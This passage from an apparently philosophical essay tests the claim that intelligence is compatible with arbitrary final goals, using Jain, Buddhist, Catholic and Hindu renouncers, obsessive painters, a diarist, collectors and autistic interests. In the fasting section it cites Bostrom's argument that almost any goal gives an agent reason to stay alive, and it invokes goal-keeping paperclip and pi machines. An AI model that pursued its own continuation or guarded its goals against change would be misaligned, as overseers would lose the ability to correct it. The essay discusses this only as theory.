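| Religious | 7% | The path of salvation, scripture, an experience in meditation |
| Inspired by a relative | 7% | A family member, or a relative's initiation |
| Social | 6% | Fear of marriage, status, wanting a meaningful life |

Much of the gap between the 7% here for religious experience and doctrine and 59 of Boradiya's 100 probably comes from how the motives were sorted. A woman who renounced after watching her brother die would count as "psychological", although both Jains and Buddhists think the sight of death ought to turn a person towards religion. The Buddha is supposed to have left home after seeing an old man, a sick man and a corpse. Wanting a meaningful life counted as "social", which is an even odder label. The 7% therefore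 doesn't measure the share of nuns who want liberation.

These are also reasons for entering, recalled long afterwards. The members had taken initiation at an average age of 20 and were 52 on average when surveyed. A woman's goals after thirty years in an order may have little to do with her reasons for joining. Symon retells the story of Kesar, a girl whose stepmother punished her and refused to feed her. Her father took her to some nuns, who nursed her back to health. By Symon's account, their care made her want to become a nun, and she joined them at 13.

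Other evidence suggests that some women do treat the order as a means. Symon counts access to education among the motives for renouncing, since a nun can take a degree and even a doctorate in Jain scripture. Sethi found that women and girls thought monastic work such as mentoring more rewarding than their role in a household. If the order is partly a way of getting an education and some independence, women who can get these things elsewhere should enter less often. They seem to, since few Terapanth nuns come from wealthy city families. Nuns explained this by saying that rich women have more freedom, entertainment and chances to develop themselves. But they also said that village women see more of monks and nuns, so the difference might come from familiarity rather than a lack of alternatives.

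Attempts to find a hidden cause behind the stated reasons have had less success. An earlier researcher, Goonasekera, found that 82% of a sample of 75 Terapanth renouncers were middle children, which fitted a Freudian theory that middle children are short of affection. In a later sample of 137, the figure was 61%, about what one would expect from the size of their families. Even if the theory had held up, it would have identified a cause of renunciation rather than the renouncers' purpose.

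Vallely noticed that members of the Terapanth treat wanting to belong to the group, or being drawn to a charismatic leader, as a sign of spiritual purity rather than a social motive. So a girl who joins the order because she cannot bear to be parted from a nun she admires will learn that her impulse was religious, and she may sincerely say so to an interviewer thirty years later. She may be right. If living among holy people is part of a holy life, loving one of them is not obviously a worldly distraction from it. But an outsider cannot tell from the word "spiritual" which motives she had.

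One canonical Jain text lists ten grounds for renouncing the world, among them anger, poverty, illness, an insult and affection for a son who has already become a monk. Another passage ranks four kinds of renunciation, from a faultless one down to the worst. The compilers evidently expected mixed motives and did not think that a poor reason for renouncing made someone a fraud.

### Fasting to death

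Some Jains end their lives by giving up food, a practice called *sallekhana* or *santhara*. Religion News Service's *Aid to dying* (2016) describes how, in 1989, enthusiastic nuns at Ladnun hurried a visiting scholar in to see Sadhvi Kesharji, a nun in her eighties who had taken the santhara vow 28 days earlier. The most widely quoted estimate is about 240 such deaths a year, according to Jain Avenue's *Research on Santhara Amid Legal Disputation*, though it rests on press reports from 1994 to 2003. A 2009 estimate put the number at 550.

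Fasting to death is good evidence that fasting is not the person's final goal, even though it looks like extreme devotion to a narrow end. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to stay alive, because a living agent can do more for its goal than a dead one. A man who wanted to fast as much as possible would therefore eat carefully between fasts so that he could go on fasting for decades.

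Amarchand-ji Nahar, a businessman in Jaipur, retired early, moved into a tiny windowless room in the family mansion and for his last years fasted at least every other day. On the days he ate, he weighed and measured his grain and water. Breaking a long fast is dangerous, and other Jains came to him to learn which foods they could safely eat and how much. He clearly knew how to keep a fasting person alive. Then, as an old man, he undertook a last fast. His daughter, a Jain nun, recounted with great pride that it went on for 36 days, the final 24 of them without water.

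What he wanted depends on how one understands the fast. Chapple's *A Jain Ethic for the End of Life* describes it as a technique for securing a better rebirth, which would make it a means. But Jain teaching also supports seeing the fast as the completion of non-violence rather than a means to it. Jains believe that tiny creatures fill the air, the water and the soil, so a person kills merely by walking. Even the rite in which Jains confess the harm they have done begins with a confession of the harm they are about to do while performing it. If having a body means killing, a person can stop completely only by giving up the body.

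One could separate the two interpretations by asking whether a dying Jain would accept a pill that guaranteed the same rebirth. Nobody seems to have asked, but the *Tattvārtha Sūtra*, an early summary of Jain doctrine, suggests an answer. Its list of faults that spoil a death by fasting includes wishing to live longer, wishing to die sooner and hoping for pleasures in the next life as a reward, so a person who fasted only for a pleasant rebirth would be doing it wrong.

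That favours the second interpretation as an account of the ideal. Individual Jains may still hope for a good rebirth, just as Christians taught to love God for his own sake may still look forward to heaven. The courts have heard arguments over whether the fast is suicide, which is illegal, and Jain Avenue notes that the transcripts include complaints about the lack of field studies. So there are few careful records of what people felt while fasting, although many texts describe what they should feel.

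The fast is also less drastic than it appears for someone who believes in rebirth. Nahar thought he was lightening a soul that had already lived countless lives and might live many more, not ending his existence. Given that belief, his behaviour was orderly and well planned, and Hume would have directed any criticism at the belief.

### Buddhist monks and nuns

Some of the clearest examples of instrumental motives come from the Buddhist monastic code. *The Early Saṃgha and the Laity* (Brekke, 1997) collects its stories of people who joined the order for the wrong reasons. Soldiers joined to avoid fighting, and a debtor joined to avoid his creditors. A group of boys joined for an easy life, then got up in the night and cried for food. Sick people joined because monks would nurse them and because the physician Jīvaka treated monks but was too busy to see ordinary patients. In one of these stories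 a man leaves the order as soon as he recovers, which shows that being a monk was a means to seeing a doctor. The Buddha then bars people with his disease from joining.

The stories may not be accurate history, but monks are unlikely to have made rules against motives they never encountered. Brekke interprets them using the psychologist Gordon Allport's distinction between people who use religion for some other purpose and people who value it as an end in itself. This is close to the difference between instrumental and final goals, but it has no separate category for a practice that someone values as part of a larger religious life, and most of the difficult cases are of that kind.

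The anthropologist Melford Spiro lived in a village in central Burma for 14 months in 1961–62. Brekke reports that the Burmese distinguished three motives for becoming a monk: religion, escape from the miseries of ordinary life, and the wish for an easy life. Most of Spiro's informants thought that most monks had joined to escape misery or to live easily, and that there would be only a fifth as many monks if monastic life were harder. The monks themselves gave nobler reasons. Spiro thought that worldly motives mattered a great deal, partly because almost all the monks came from poor village families and lived better in the monastery than they would have at home. But a poor boy who becomes a monk for religious reasons also ends up living better, so his gain is consistent with either account.

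Spiro also used Rorschach tests, in which people say what they see in inkblots, and concluded that Burmese monks had serious emotional conflicts. He argued that the monastery gave them a respectable way to live with these conflicts. The tests are weak evidence because scoring them depends heavily on the interpreter. Psychologists also later found that widely used norms made many healthy Americans look disturbed, so it is hard to know what a Burmese monk's answers mean. If Spiro was right, he explained why monastic life suited certain men, but not what they wanted from it.

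In 1971, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained instead that much of the Buddhism in Spiro's book consisted of answers to leading questions he had taken from sacred texts, which made it very formal, "as with a catechism". The reviewer also noted that Spiro called monks with religious goals genuine and monks with worldly goals bogus. That division has no obvious place for monks who wanted both nirvana and good food, though most monks may have had such mixed goals.

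Holmes Welch writes in *The Buddhist Career* that the reason Chinese monks most often gave him for their way of life was that monastery life was so peaceful, or *ch'ing-ching*. Welch was not sure what they meant. The term can mean either ordinary quiet or the purity that Buddhists seek. China had been in turmoil for a century, and the monks may have wanted to get away from it. A monk who wanted quiet might have been just as happy in any quiet place, but one who wanted purity would have seen the monastery as the place to work on it.

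Welch also describes men who entered in middle age, including successful businessmen, officials and army officers. They left their families because they wanted to work harder at religious exercises without interruption. He thinks it is a mistake to suppose most Chinese monks were fleeing hunger or disappointment, though he says many were. Hunger probably doesn't explain why a businessman would give up a comfortable house for a meditation hall.

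Robert Buswell spent five years as a Zen monk in Korea before he became a scholar, and described the life in *The Zen Monastic Experience* (1992). Many of the monks he knew spent little time meditating and instead cooked, kept accounts, looked after the buildings or ran the office. He concluded that living a disciplined life mattered most to them, more than any sudden experience of enlightenment. This is the most promising monastic evidence for step 2. If monks would keep up the discipline after they had stopped expecting enlightenment, they must value it as more than a means to enlightenment. But the discipline covers everything from growing vegetables to settling quarrels, so it is hardly a narrow end.

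Joanna Cook did fieldwork at a meditation monastery in northern Thailand for *Meditation in Modern Buddhism*. Many of its residents were *mae chee*, women who shave their heads, wear white and keep eight or ten precepts but cannot take full ordination. They gain little from their status. The state denies them the reduced fares that monks get because it regards them as laywomen, yet it also denies them the vote on the grounds that they have renounced the world. Cook found that people at the monastery had ordained for different reasons, but all saw ordination as a chance to work on themselves.

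Their agreement is partly the result of training. Cook describes how newcomers learn to interpret their experience through three Buddhist principles: that everything changes, that nothing satisfies for long, and that there is no lasting self. They learn to see an aching knee or a wandering mind as an illustration of all three. A woman who arrived because her marriage had collapsed will in time be able to explain her life sincerely in these terms. This also makes Hume's test hard to apply, because it requires taking away the belief that justifies her way of life, and she has learned to find evidence for that belief in everything she feels.

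Scholars disagree about whether nuns value renunciation for the independence it brings. Symon thinks renunciation empowers Jain nuns because it frees them from husbands and in-laws and lets them become teachers. Nirmala Salgado rejects the assumption that power must come from resisting someone. According to a 2015 review of her *Buddhist Nuns and Gendered Practice*, she argues that for nuns in Sri Lanka, power comes from renouncing selfhood, marriage and property, and so from moral discipline. If Symon is right, some nuns might accept the same independence in another form, but on Salgado's account the offer would make no sense to them, because they would have to give up the discipline to accept it. Symon and Salgado were writing about different countries and religions, so both may be right.

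### A convent in Mexico

Rebecca Lester spent 18 months in a Catholic convent in central Mexico with a group of postulants, young women in the first stage of training to be nuns. The postulants were trying to find out whether God was calling them. They had earlier felt that something was wrong in their lives, and in *Jesus in Our Wombs* (2005) Lester describes how they learned to see that feeling as the beginning of the call.

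The Church treats postulancy as a period of discernment, in which a woman may discover that she has no vocation. If she decides that God wants her to marry, she is supposed to leave, and nobody should think that she has failed. So a postulant who accepts this teaching would go home if convent life did not serve God. The rules, the habit and the hours of prayer matter to her only if God wants them from her. Her goal is to do what God wants, which might have been to work and raise a family instead.

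A nun who has taken her final vows, however, has promised God this particular life, so for her keeping the promise is part of serving him. A practice she would once have kept only as long as it helped her serve God can in this way become part of serving him, without any change in what she ultimately wants.

Lester found that the postulants also had a more worldly reason for their choice. Becoming a nun was partly a stand against modern values. They thought modern society had lost sight of what it was to be a woman, and they hoped to recover it in the convent. These were young women in one convent, and another might have attracted people with no such interest. But their example shows how much a person can find to care about in a life that looks to a visitor like praying and scrubbing floors.

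### Hindu ascetics and the raised arm

Fewer Hindu women than men renounce the world, and those who do are more likely to attract suspicion. DeNapoli recorded the life stories of female ascetics in Rajasthan for *By the Sweetness of the Tongue* (2009) and found three recurring themes: duty, destiny and devotion. Of these, only devotion is much evidence of what a woman wants. A woman who tells a visitor that destiny made her an ascetic is not stating a desire, and it may be wise not to state one where people expect women to marry.

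Larger samples have the same problem. In a survey of 3,699 women in six Hindu religious organisations, about 82% said they joined out of personal inclination or commitment to the faith or a teacher, and 18% cited circumstances such as money troubles or lack of family support. All of them had stayed for at least ten years. A woman with no money and a strong faith could truthfully have given either answer, and neither would show whether she valued her daily practice for its own sake.

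Of the ascetics, Amar Bharati seems closest to Bostrom's sand-counter. He became famous for holding up his right arm for decades. Bhattacharya and Reuben N V (2010), in *'Hands up' sadhu does it for world peace*, found him at the Kumbh Mela, a vast religious gathering, at Haridwar in northern India. The arm was thin and bony and stuck out at a strange angle, and its nails had grown into ringlets. He said the world's anger and fighting had disillusioned him, so he had raised his hand for peace. Other members of his sect had followed him, one of them 25 years earlier.

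When the reporters asked how a raised arm would help, he gave a spirited speech about hatred and war but did not explain the connection. He may still have had one in mind, because Hindus have long believed that austerity gives an ascetic a power he can use for other purposes. Either way, his goal was not arbitrary, since he could point to something good about it that few people would dispute, namely world peace.

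The details of his life are less certain. NDTV's *Amar Bharati* says that he worked in a New Delhi bank and had a wife and three children, but walked out in 1970 and raised his arm three years later to support peace. Kazinform's *Indian Sadhu keeps his arm raised for 43 years* gives a similar account, but says he did it out of devotion to the god Shiva and to cut his remaining ties to worldly luxury. Yet he told the reporters in 2010 that he had become a holy man at the age of seven and had been one for 55 years, which contradicts the story of the bank job and the marriage. He also said he had raised his arm 32 years earlier, in about 1978. He would say only that he had wanted to become a saint, "so I became one". These sources are too inconsistent for his case to be strong evidence.

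Even if we had a complete and accurate biography of Bharati, his arm would be a poor measure of his persistence. Kazinform reports that it had withered and become stuck, and that the pain had gone. Once his shoulder had locked, the arm would have stayed where it was even if he had lost all interest in peace and Shiva. A monk who gets up at three every morning, by contrast, has to decide to do it again the next day.

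When asked yet again about world peace, he said with some irritation that he needed money to go to the United States and "get my hand fixed". He may have been joking. If he meant it, he might have had the hand fixed given the choice, and he did not want the raised arm for its own sake.

### What the interviews would miss

The argument from devotees needs one person to satisfy both step 2 and step 3, and these lives give it little support. If the narrow end is the practice itself, such as sweeping, fasting or holding up an arm, step 2 usually fails, because the renouncer wants the practice as a means to something else or as part of it. If the end is liberation or union with God, step 2 may well be true, but step 3 fails, because renouncers can say at length what is good about that end. Such an end is also not especially narrow, since it can include teaching, nursing, scholarship and friendship.

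Someone defending the independence of intelligence and goals could still use the weaker claim that intelligent people disagree deeply about what is good. A contented atheist may not think the Jain goal of eternal, motionless bliss at the top of the universe is worth even a small sacrifice. But the atheist and the Jain also disagree about whether souls exist, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement is about values.

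Monks and nuns also differ from Bostrom's imaginary machines in having mixed motives. A nun may want liberation and an education, and she may also enjoy the other nuns' company. If she stays for fifty years, any of these may have kept her there through hard times, so her persistence can't be attributed to one end alone.

But interviews with renouncers are also biased against finding arbitrary ends, because the traditions disapprove of such ends. One Jain children's book tells of a man who took pleasure and pride all his life in peeling mangoes so that the skin came off in one piece. In his next life he is a criminal, and his sentence is to be skinned alive. He is about as close as religious literature comes to Rawls's grass counter, and the story warns children against being like him. A novice might simply love sweeping floors, and would go on doing it even if there were no insects and no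 karma. Her teachers would tell her that she sweeps out of compassion for small creatures, and would praise her for it, so she would probably give an anthropologist the same reason.

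## Lives given to counting, copying and collecting

People who count, copy or collect outside any religion seldom have teachers to give them reasons, and the things they spend their lives on look more like grains of sand or paperclips. If anyone has arbitrary ends, these people are the most likely to. So their lives are the best test of step 3 in the argument from devotees, the claim that a devotee can point to nothing good about the end beyond wanting it.

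### How Opałka painted the numbers

Opałka used white paint and a brush of the smallest standard size. He began at the top left corner of a canvas 196 cm high and 135 cm wide, painted the numbers in rows, and stopped at the bottom right. He started the next canvas, or "Detail" as he called each one, with the next number. The first Detail ran from 1 to 35,327 and took him about seven months. According to an obituary reproduced in Aphelis' *Roman Opalka, Polish painter, 1931-2011*, there are 233 Details.

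He kept to the sequence but changed almost everything else. He painted the first Detail in white on black, then tried a grey background and red on red. Within a few years he was recording his voice as he said each number in Polish. After each session he photographed himself in front of the canvas, always in the same kind of shirt and with the same blank expression. From 1972 he made each background about 1% whiter than the one before, and by 2008 he was painting white on white, a colour he called "white well earned". He must have wanted more than painted numbers, because that goal alone gave him no reason to make them so hard to see.

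*Time Passing* (Opalka, De Jongh and Gold, 2011) recounts minute by minute a day that Karlyn De Jongh and Sarah Gold spent at Opalka's house in France in June 2010. He was 78 and could stand at the easel for only about an hour a day. He needed his glasses to find the last number he had painted. He reached 5,591,678 that day and added another 15,571 numbers before his death 14 months later, or about 37 a day.

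Money doesn't explain why he started. He told his visitors that a museum in Łódź paid about $50 for the first Detail, and that his first wife asked what they were going to live on. He also kept making prints until 1970. One Polish museum director promised a year's stipend to anyone who could get him to stop.

### What he wanted the numbers to do

Before he painted numbers, Opałka tried to represent time as an hourglass, in pictures made of hundreds of dots. He was dissatisfied because an hourglass runs for three minutes and then repeats itself. The dots also looked alike, so nobody could tell how far he had got. Numbers solved both problems, since each one is different and the sequence never repeats. In a text published by Les presses du réel, he describes the sequence as a picture of irreversible time and compares it to a lifelong walk in which every step carries the weight of all the earlier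 ones.

He spent almost a year on sketches, testing how large the numerals should be and whether a 4 should look like a chair or a hill. He began with 1 because he thought zero lay outside the painting, and he said that a child's life does not start from zero either.

How Opałka treated mistakes is better evidence of what he wanted than anything he said about time. If he painted a wrong number, he left it there. He did not make errors on purpose, but he thought that an error, once made, was part of his life, and that he could no more remove it than undo a wrong turn on a walk. He was not trying to produce a correct list, whereas William Shanks would surely have wanted to correct the wrong digits in his value of pi.

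He also ignored the obvious ways to get further, such as using rubber stamps, painting smaller figures or hiring assistants. He told De Jongh and Gold that he could not have asked another person to do the work for him. This suggests that painting the numbers himself was part of his end rather than a means to it, since nobody else's counting would have recorded his life.

### Whether another sequence would have served

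In 1965 Opałka could have chosen to paint only the even numbers and still met every requirement he gave for a picture of time. They never repeat, they never run out, and each one shows how far the painter has got. The Smart Set's *Running the Numbers* observes that he could also have counted backwards and still been heading for infinity. The decimal digits of pi would not have worked. They go on forever, but a painted 7 looks the same wherever it comes in the sequence, so he would have lost his place, as he did with his dots.

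He did become attached to particular numbers. Sosnowska lists the milestones that mattered to him: 1, 22, 333, 4444 and so on. He hoped to reach 7,777,777 and knew that he could never reach 88,888,888. At his average rate of about 122,000 numbers a year, the first would have taken 64 years and the second about 730. The sound of the numbers in Polish also moved him. When he came to a million, he said the word for "one", painted six zeros in silence, and only then said "million". His eyes seemed to fill with tears when he acted this out for visitors almost forty years later. If he had painted only the even numbers, the sequence would still have included a million but not 7,777,777.

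An arbitrary object is different from an arbitrary end. An object is arbitrary if the person could have chosen a different one at the start and served the same end equally well. For example, the side of the road a country drives on is arbitrary, but there is a very good reason for everyone to drive on the same side. Opałka's numbers were a fairly arbitrary object, although most sequences would not have served his end. That end was to show a life as it passes, and it was not arbitrary, because he could say what he thought was good about it.

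An arbitrary object of devotion can also become hard to replace. A couple might have danced to any of a dozen songs at their wedding, but thirty years later they don't want to hear a different one. If Opałka had switched to even numbers in 1990, he would have turned one work into two. He said that painting a few numbers and moving on would have been a gimmick. Someone who met him only in old age could easily conclude that he wanted the whole numbers for their own sake.

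Bostrom's machine calculates the decimals of pi for no further purpose, so it has no basis for considering whether another number's decimals would do just as well. Opałka could consider alternatives to the numbers he painted, and he had worked on other things as a painter for almost a decade before he settled on them.

Opałka repeatedly called his work nonsense, though he also had several possible reasons for doing it. He told De Jongh and Gold that it had no sense, and when they asked whether he had done something good for society, he said no. This testimony would satisfy step 3 if he meant that there was nothing good about the work. But he thought that life itself had no meaning and that no other work had shown this so strongly, which is a reason for doing it. He also said that painting had rescued him from suicide. He called the work a sacrifice to the history of art, and expected to be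 remembered in that history along with very few of his contemporaries. It is hard to know which of these reasons moved him.

### Peter Dreher's glass

In 1974 the German painter Peter Dreher painted an empty water glass. According to Arsenal Contemporary's *In the Studio with Peter Dreher*, he meant to paint the glass only five or six times but found he could not stop. He painted it more than 5,000 times, life-size and against a neutral background, in one series by day and another by night.

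Dreher was less single-minded than this makes him sound and, like Shanks, falls short of being a devotee. The novelist Lynne Tillman writes in the introduction to her interview with him, *Peter Dreher*, that she had heard he did the same painting every day. But he had made a little over 2,500 by the mid-1990s, or about one every three days. He also painted landscapes, flowers and skulls, and was a professor of painting for almost thirty years.

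The glass was probably an arbitrary object. Osmos' *Picture Perfect* argues that repetition made the act of painting the real subject and also let viewers see the glass afresh each time. A jar or plain bottle might have served as well, but perhaps not an opaque mug, since much of the variety in the pictures comes from changing light and reflections. Dreher called the series *Day by Day, Good Day*, after a saying of the Chinese Zen master Yunmen, which suggests that he valued the attention he gave the glass each day.

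Dreher said that he would stop when the motivation stopped. An agent whose final goal was to paint the glass would try to keep its motivation, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Dreher was content to let his motivation lapse, which makes it more likely that he wanted something he got from painting the glass, though his remark doesn't mention what, and would have stopped once he no longer got it.

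### Robert Shields's diary

Robert Shields, a retired minister and English teacher in Dayton, Washington, had much more trouble saying what his work was for. From 1972 until a stroke stopped him in 1997, he recorded everything he did, often in five-minute entries. He noted what he ate and what it cost, the readings on several thermometers, his dreams and every visit to the toilet. He taped in receipts and some of his nose hair. The diary runs to about 37.5 million words, according to WSU Libraries' *'Way Ahead of His Time'*, or about 4,100 a day.

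Shields gave up other things for his diary. In The Seattle Times' *A Life, Single Spaced* (1994), he insisted that he controlled the diary rather than the other way round, but confirmed that he had avoided overnight trips for ten years because he would fall too far behind. He gave Washington State University about $75,000 from the sale of his business to look after the diary, while he lived on a small pension and juggled credit-card debts.

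He was capable of other work. He had taught English, ghostwritten books and dissertations, and run a company that prepared manuscripts for publication. He had also memorised about a tenth of the Bible.

Reporters kept asking Robert Shields why he kept his diary, and he gave them different answers. In The Seattle Times' *The Energizer Diarist Keeps Going 24 Years, Writes Every 5 Minutes* (1996), he said, "I don't know why I do it," and denied that he wanted immortality or was trying to help historians. "We are driven by compulsions we don't know," he said. Yet in a diary entry from January of that year, printed in Washington State Magazine's *Diary excerpts from the Robert Shields Papers*, he wrote that he was not doing it for his own satisfaction and hoped it would be useful to the human race. In The Spokesman-Review's *A Life's Work*, he first doubted that anyone would read it and soon afterwards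 recommended it to future researchers.

Two of his remarks suggest that he saw some value in the diary that he found hard to name, though he may have had no reason for keeping it and made one up when a journalist pressed him. He said that if he didn't write something down, it was as if it had never happened. When a radio interviewer asked what would happen if he stopped, he said it would be like turning off his life. Many people who photograph their children feel a mild form of this. At 18, he wrote in an earlier diary that he hoped a later reader would bring his words back to life. An archivist quoted in Washington State Magazine's *The constant diarist* (2025) suggests instead that writing may have helped him process his thoughts.

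A camera running day and night would have recorded more of his life than he could type. He should have welcomed one if he wanted to keep his life from being forgotten, but he would have had little use for it if he wanted to type or to turn his day into sentences.

Shields may also have kept the diary only to relieve an urge, the way some people compulsively wash their hands. He admitted to "an obsession of sorts" when the head of an organisation concerned with compulsions telephoned him. But his attitude was closer to that of a person with a final goal. One of his daughters said that he did not want to be cured, and he said cheerfully that he would go on until he ran out.

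### G. H. Hardy's defence of mathematics

The English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) to justify a life spent on number theory and analysis. He begins by separating whether a man's work is worth doing from why he does it. He thinks someone with real talent can honestly answer that he does it because it is the one thing he does well. Hardy did not remember having any passion for mathematics as a boy. He wanted to beat other boys in examinations, and mathematics seemed the best way to do it.

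He claimed to have added something beautiful and lasting to knowledge, though he wrote that by practical standards the value of his mathematical life was nil. He also believed that some mathematics was worth much more than other mathematics. One of his examples of trivial mathematics was that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of themselves written backwards (4 × 2178 and 9 × 1089). He thought this was suitable for a puzzle column but of little interest to a mathematician, since nothing important follows from it.

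Hardy would presumably have thought the same of 7,777,777, which looks special only because we write numbers in base ten. Opałka cared a great deal about how numbers looked and sounded, and hardly at all about theorems. Both men gave decades to the whole numbers but wanted very different things from them. So we can know what someone is devoted to and still know almost nothing about what they want from it.

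### Hobbyists and collectors

These four men are unusual, and three of them had an audience to impress. The sociologist Robert Stebbins studied less famous enthusiasts. In work summarised in *Amateurs, Professionals, and Serious Leisure* (1992), he interviewed and observed people in music, theatre, archaeology, astronomy, baseball, football, magic and stand-up comedy. He called a pursuit serious leisure when people find it so absorbing that they make something like a career of it, acquiring skill and knowledge and persevering through difficulties such as stage fright or cold nights at a telescope.

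They described much the same rewards from field to field: developing their abilities, expressing themselves, accomplishing something, belonging to a group and feeling renewed after work. A magician and an amateur astronomer do very different things, yet each could give most of the other's reasons. This supports the idea that objects vary more than ends do. But Stebbins chose fields with clubs, teams and audiences, so his sample would not have included someone who counted things alone, who might have fewer reasons to give.

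Collectors look more like the paperclip-maker, because they pile up objects they do not use. In the summer of 1986 the consumer researcher Russell Belk and several colleagues travelled across the United States, interviewing and filming people about their possessions. *Collectors and Collecting* (Belk, Wallendorf and colleagues, 1988), which drew on that trip and later interviews, found that people seldom decide to start a collection. Someone is given a china elephant, buys another to go with it, and then receives elephants every Christmas, so the choice of elephants is largely arbitrary.

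Collectors are less arbitrary in what they do next. Belk's definition of collecting requires that the objects form a set and are not identical. A stamp collector has little use for a duplicate stamp, except to swap. For Bostrom's machine, the billionth paperclip is as good as the first. A person who collected paperclips would want different makes, sizes and dates, and would probably learn a lot about the history of stationery.

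Belk and his colleagues also found that collectors both want to complete their sets and fear doing so. Some avoid the problem by starting another collection or raising their standards, for example by replacing worn pieces with perfect ones. If they wanted only to own the full set, they would have nothing to fear, so they must also want the search, or the expertise and standing that come with it. Some collectors say they are rescuing things other people would throw away, a reason a museum curator might also give.

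### Callings and passions

Zookeepers show how much people will give up for one kind of work. For *The Call of the Wild* (2009), Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson interviewed 23 American zookeepers and then surveyed 982 keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. More than four in five had college degrees, but they earned less than $25,000 a year on average. Much of the work is preparing food and clearing up dung.

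Many of the keepers said that they were born to work with animals. That alone is close to saying that they just want to, because it describes the keeper and gives no reason why animals matter. But they also believed their gift created a duty, much as Protestant reformers had thought that God gave people talents for a purpose, and they talked about the animals' welfare and the survival of species. In the survey, keepers with a stronger sense of calling found more meaning in their work, were more willing to sacrifice pay and comfort, and were more inclined to think the zoo had a moral duty to its animals. Few people would be puzzled that someone wants to look after an elephant, even if it means shovelling dung.

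The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes two kinds of passion for an activity. People with a harmonious passion choose to do it and can fit it into the rest of their lives. People with an obsessive passion feel that they have to do it, often because their self-esteem depends on it. In *Les passions de l'âme*, Vallerand, Blanchard and colleagues (2003) developed a questionnaire to measure both kinds, using 539 college students. The students spent an average of about 8.5 hours a week on their chosen activity and had done it for almost six years, so most were keen hobbyists rather than devotees.

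Vallerand's team later questioned cyclists in Quebec in August and contacted them again in February, when the roads are icy. The 30% or so who were still cycling outdoors had scored higher on obsessive passion than those who had stopped, but no higher on harmonious passion. Shields, who would not spend a night away from home because of his diary, resembles the winter cyclists.

This research cannot show whether anyone has an arbitrary end, because Vallerand defines a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that a person likes and considers important. Someone who spent every evening counting gravel but saw no importance in it would not have a passion by this definition. The cyclists do show that people can continue an activity after the usual reasons for it have weakened. An obsessive cyclist may still have a reason to ride in February, such as not wanting to feel like a quitter,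 but that reason has little to do with enjoying cycling.

### Focused interests in autistic people

Many autistic people have intense interests in subjects such as trains, maps, animals or computers. Outsiders often find the choice baffling, so these interests might seem good examples of arbitrary ends. Researchers can also use them to test directly whether narrow interests go with low ability.

Bishop, Richler and Lord (2006) examined 830 autistic children under 12 in *Association Between Restricted and Repetitive Behaviors and Nonverbal IQ in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*. Most repetitive behaviours, such as finger-flicking or using objects repetitively, were more common among children with lower nonverbal IQs, especially at older ages, but intense, narrow interests were more common among those with higher IQs. So within this group, greater ability does not seem to broaden what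 children want.

Part of this result may come from how researchers classify behaviour. They would say that a boy who spins the wheels of a toy train for hours uses objects repetitively, but that a boy who memorises the wheel arrangements of locomotives has a narrow interest. Both may be fascinated by wheels, but only the second has the language and memory to make them a subject of study. Ability might change the form of an interest without making the interest more likely.

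Most of these interests are also less narrow and less permanent than people often assume. Nowell and colleagues surveyed the parents of 1,992 autistic children and teenagers for *Characterization of Special Interests in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2021). The children had nine current interests on average, and their past interests had typically lasted between one and two years. *Special Interests and Subjective Wellbeing in Autistic Adults* (Grove, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2018) found that about two-thirds of 687 autistic adults in the Netherlands had a special interest, and most of those had more than one. Having such interests was linked to greater wellbeing, except among people who pursued them very intensely.

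Autistic adults can usually say what they like about their interests. They often mention learning, becoming absorbed, and the calm of a subject that follows rules when other people do not. A railway timetable offers all of these. Someone who studies it may see how hundreds of services fit together on a few tracks, even if it looks like a pointless list to someone who only wants to catch a train. Researchers should not call an end arbitrary just because they don't share it.

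### Which ends are arbitrary

The table sorts these cases by whether another object would have served just as well, and by what reasons the person could give for pursuing their goal.

| Case | Would another object have served? | Good that the person could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Opałka | A few other endless sequences, at the start | Showing a life pass; a place in the history of art |
| Dreher | Probably another plain, reflective object | Attention to each day; painting itself |
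| Shields | Perhaps a film of his life | Usefulness to posterity on some days, nothing on others |
| Hardy | Few things he could do as well | Beauty and permanence |
| Collectors | Almost any varied set of things | Order, expertise, rescuing objects |
| Zookeepers | Few, since they care about animals | The animals' welfare; duty |
| Autistic people with focused interests | Often, since many interests change | Knowledge, absorption, calm |

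Mastery, order, recognition and calm turn up repeatedly, and none is an arbitrary thing to want. Even Opałka had a craft to improve. He learned how to stand and breathe for hours, and he tried to load his brush with enough paint to finish a seven-digit number.

Someone who thinks a capable mind can serve almost any end could fairly reply that these rewards are available almost anywhere. If people can find mastery and calm in numbers, glasses or china elephants, the rewards explain why they devote themselves to something but not why they chose that thing. So human behaviour can take nearly as many forms as Armstrong supposes. But the rewards do limit the choice. Opałka gave up his dots because he could not tell them apart, and collectors lose interest in duplicates. Designing a machine that made paperclips might take great skill, but a billion identical paperclips offer little to learn or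 put in order. The objects in Bostrom's examples are among the least likely to give people what they usually get from devotion.

Shields comes closest to having a final goal with no further reason behind it. He was competent at other things, kept going for 25 years, did not want a cure, and sometimes could name nothing good about what he was doing. Fame cannot have motivated him at first, because he had been writing for about two decades before the national press took much notice. The best test would be whether he would have kept typing if he had known that someone would burn every page when he died. He gave most of his savings to have the pages preserved and asked the university to keep the boxes closed until he and his wife were both dead, so it seems he wanted someone to read the pages, even if he would never know who.

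## Whether the reasons were found after the commitment

Most of the devotees described so far could say what was good about their ends, though Robert Shields could do so only on some days. But people can think of a good reason for doing something long after they have started. Vallely found that members of the Terapanth learn to see worldly motives for joining as spiritual ones, and Opałka came to understand his project slowly, as he painted it.

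Rationalization here means giving reasons for a commitment after making it, when those reasons did not cause it. If devotees rationalize, their commitments may be more arbitrary than their explanations suggest. A nun who first sees some good in her way of life after five years had an arbitrary end until then, but no longer does. If nearly everyone in her position eventually finds a reason, though, people may be unable to live for long with a commitment they have no reason for. That would be evidence against the stability claim, at least for humans.

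A reason found after a commitment began can still sustain it. A man who marries for money may come to love his wife and stay with her after the money is gone. His love explains why he is still married but not why he proposed, so it helps to ask separately what began a commitment and what keeps it going.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

People can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure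 rises to at most 26% if it includes people who said afterwards that they had suspected something.

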